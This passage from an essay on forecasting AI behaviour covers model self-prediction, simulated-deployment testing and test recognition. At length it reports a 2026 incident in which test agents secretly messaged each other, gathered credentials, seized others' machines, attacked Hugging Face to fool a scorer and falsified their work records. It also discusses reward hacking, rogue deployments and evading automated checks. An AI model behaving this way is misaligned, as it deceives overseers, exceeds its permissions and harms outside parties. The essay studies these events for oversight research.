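| The exact test questions, with the model asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
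| The average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Models' accounts of themselves were flattering and almost worthless as forecasts. For behaviours where a high rate was harmful, models gave figures about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger models did not predict their own behaviour detectably better than smaller ones, although the data could not rule out a small improvement.

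The behaviour of other models was the best guide on average, but it worked only where models behave alike. For reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend, the correlation was 0.89. For Anthropic's agentic misalignment scenarios it was 0.30, and for one test of whether agents keep to company policy it was about zero. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that nearly all the reliable variation in the policy tests is specific to the individual model. An observer who knows only how AI models generally behave will therefore be least reliable at predicting agents that act on their own, which matter most in arguments about takeover.

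Blandfort and Pawar also followed Binder's idea and trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to make some narrow predictions about themselves, but the training also changed their behaviour, so each model was partly describing how it had behaved before. As with the pollster, teaching the model the forecast altered the outcome.

Other work suggests that capable models are easier to predict once an observer knows what they believe. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's belief and uses it to predict the model's decisions, such as whether it will accept a bet at given odds. For the most capable models, these predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in decisions, even when the subject and the framing were new. Weaker models were more erratic. This supports the idea that a capable agent's behaviour follows from its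 type. But a bid for control could take many forms, so it may be harder to predict than a bet, where the right choice follows directly from a belief and the odds.

Models can also study each other's plans directly. Koppl and Rosser imagined Holmes and Moriarty as programs that could read each other, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models play games in which each player submits a program, rather than a move, that its opponent can inspect. They tested how well leading models could predict and classify such programs, and watched pairs and populations of models revise them over repeated games. Some programs cooperated, some simply maximised their own payoff, and others were deceptive even though opponents could read them in full. A person studying a language model has a harder task, because nobody can read its inner workings as one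 reads a program.

### Trial runs of a copy

Like the wheat trader with an exact copy of the forecasting computer, the developers of an AI model can put a copy of the model in a situation and watch what it does. An AI cannot copy people and test them this way, so developers have an advantage that Moriarty and the CIA lacked.

The advantage depends on choosing the right situation. Blandfort and Pawar ran models on invented scenarios meant to resemble the real tests, and the results had an average correlation of only 0.14 with the behaviour they wanted to predict. The agentic misalignment scenarios were an exception, with a correlation of 0.56, higher than for any other method.

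In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used real conversations instead. They took users' conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then counted how many replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about what a tool had done. After the release, the researchers made the same count on real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

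The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts were correct in 7. Across 60 comparisons, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which measures errors as ratios.

For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's was, on average, no worse than running the copies, because many rates hardly changed. Among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed a lot, running the copies gave the closer forecast for 8.

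The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had made a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real computing environment, and calculate that without these the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Even a perfect copy of a model can give a poor forecast if its surroundings are slightly wrong. Surroundings matter even more for agents, which may open files and contact other computers hundreds of times in one task. Williams and colleagues simulated these surroundings by having another model imitate the replies of the outside systems. When that model had enough information about the original session, a model asked to pick the real session from a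 pair was right only about half the time.

People outside OpenAI can also use the method, but less accurately. Williams and colleagues used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 to predict which of two models would misbehave more, and were right in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts made from OpenAI's own recent records.

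A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of those from the simulation. Good behaviour in a recognisable test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in real use, since the model may be pooling with well-behaved models.

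A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. In the alignment tests of Williams and colleagues, the model's written reasoning mentioned a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the type of test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs of their office tasks. Nobody knows how often a model notices a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

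Testing a new model on real conversations largely keeps it from recognising the test, but it cannot show what the model would do with an opportunity that none of those conversations contains. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Old conversations also give a new model few chances to use abilities that its predecessor lacked. Trial runs therefore forecast everyday misbehaviour fairly well, but they forecast a treacherous turn poorly, because a model planning one would wait for a rare opportunity.

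### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives software with a known weakness and must use it to extract a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the weakness does not give access to the flag. The evaluation organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI afterwards, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

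OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

Early accounts assumed that the agents wanted the answers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that they had broken in to steal the answers to their test, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* also supposed they were after an answer key. Cotra (2026), who was one of METR's investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected this too.

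The agents could work out the flag for any task within hours of making contact, but they believed this would not earn them a pass. Under their instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag in any way other than the intended one, and they concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that an automated scorer would check the record of their work for this. They set out to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

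METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the reasoning that 100 agents wrote down when they joined the attack at its busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of other attempts. About 60 agents joined mainly for the scorer, and about 30 mainly for solutions or records. These figures are rough. METR's staff had no time to check the classification in detail, and they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack, had misled them.

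METR understands that OpenAI never ran the check that the agents feared, so they could have passed by handing in the flags they already had. As with the loan applicants and the secret pass mark, the agents' wrong guess did more damage than an exact one would have. An observer who knew how the scoring worked, and assumed the agents did too, would have seen no reason for the attack. Kent's analysts had made a similar mistake about Khrushchev. To guess the agents' plan, an observer had to know what they wrongly believed as well as what they wanted and could do.

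### What an observer could have foreseen

Someone who reasoned from convergent aims would have expected the agents to gather resources whatever their task, and they did. They collected passwords, got wider access to the internet and took control of machines belonging to others. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR examined, 66 expressed a general interest in shared infrastructure or credentials.

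Several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task or end their run, because the results would help the others. The same observer would probably have expected each agent to protect its own continued operation. One agent that still had a large budget reasoned that the sacrifice was rational because its own prospects were already close to zero. This fits the thesis if the whole group of copies counts as the agent, since a single run is then expendable. But an observer can't work out from the thesis in advance whether to treat a thousand copies as one agent or as separate agents.

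Nobody could have derived the target from the agents' aims either. The agents turned to Hugging Face only after one of them noticed a promising dataset there on 9 July and another found working passwords the next day. Like the date of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the target was unpredictable until shortly before the event because nobody had chosen it yet.

The agents' past behaviour was a better guide to their motive. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks or appear to finish them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power. An observer who relied on this record would have correctly expected the agents to cheat for a score.

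METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside the leading AI companies could plausibly start a small *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to remove. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, the report documents 44 incidents of cheating, overreach and deception. The report also warned that rogue deployments would soon become more robust, but Hugging Face could not have worked out from such a warning what to guard.

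In the experiments of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, agents broke rules most often when the approved way was closed. An impossible task closes it completely, so the experiments pointed to the trigger, but they would have led an observer to expect far fewer offenders. With the approved way closed, agents in the office tasks took the shortcut in about 18% of runs, whereas over 90% of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack joined in. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the models and tasks were different and agents that had found the message board were already looking for ways to cheat.

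The presence of other agents probably made a difference as well. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. Many others also recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. A trial run of a single copy would have missed the influence of other agents. Copies may also be unusually good at guessing each other's meaning. METR's investigators often saw agents understand messages that seemed too terse to make sense, perhaps because the sender was the same model working on a similar problem.

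Cotra lists five things she had wrong when the investigation began: the number of agents, how much they communicated, their goal, their willingness to make sacrifices for each other and their efforts to falsify the records of their own work. She made these mistakes even though, according to Wiblin, she had co-led METR's earlier study. She knew that models cheat on hard tasks, but she could not predict from that general knowledge what form the cheating would take.

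OpenAI had more evidence. Its researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. On 26 June, an agent that gained administrator access to an internal system found other agents leaving messages there. OpenAI wiped that system on 6 July and restarted its experiments the next day, and by the evening of 8 July agents were exchanging messages on it again. One researcher added that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in some settings, which may explain why they cooperated readily. Someone who knew all this could have foreseen the message board, if not the attack, but outsiders could not because the record was private.

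The agents did little to hide their motives from people. They wrote down their reasons as they worked, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid human detection. They mostly tried to hide things from automated checks. The outsiders guessed wrong even though OpenAI had a record of the agents' aims, and an AI that also hid its aims from its developers would be harder to guess.
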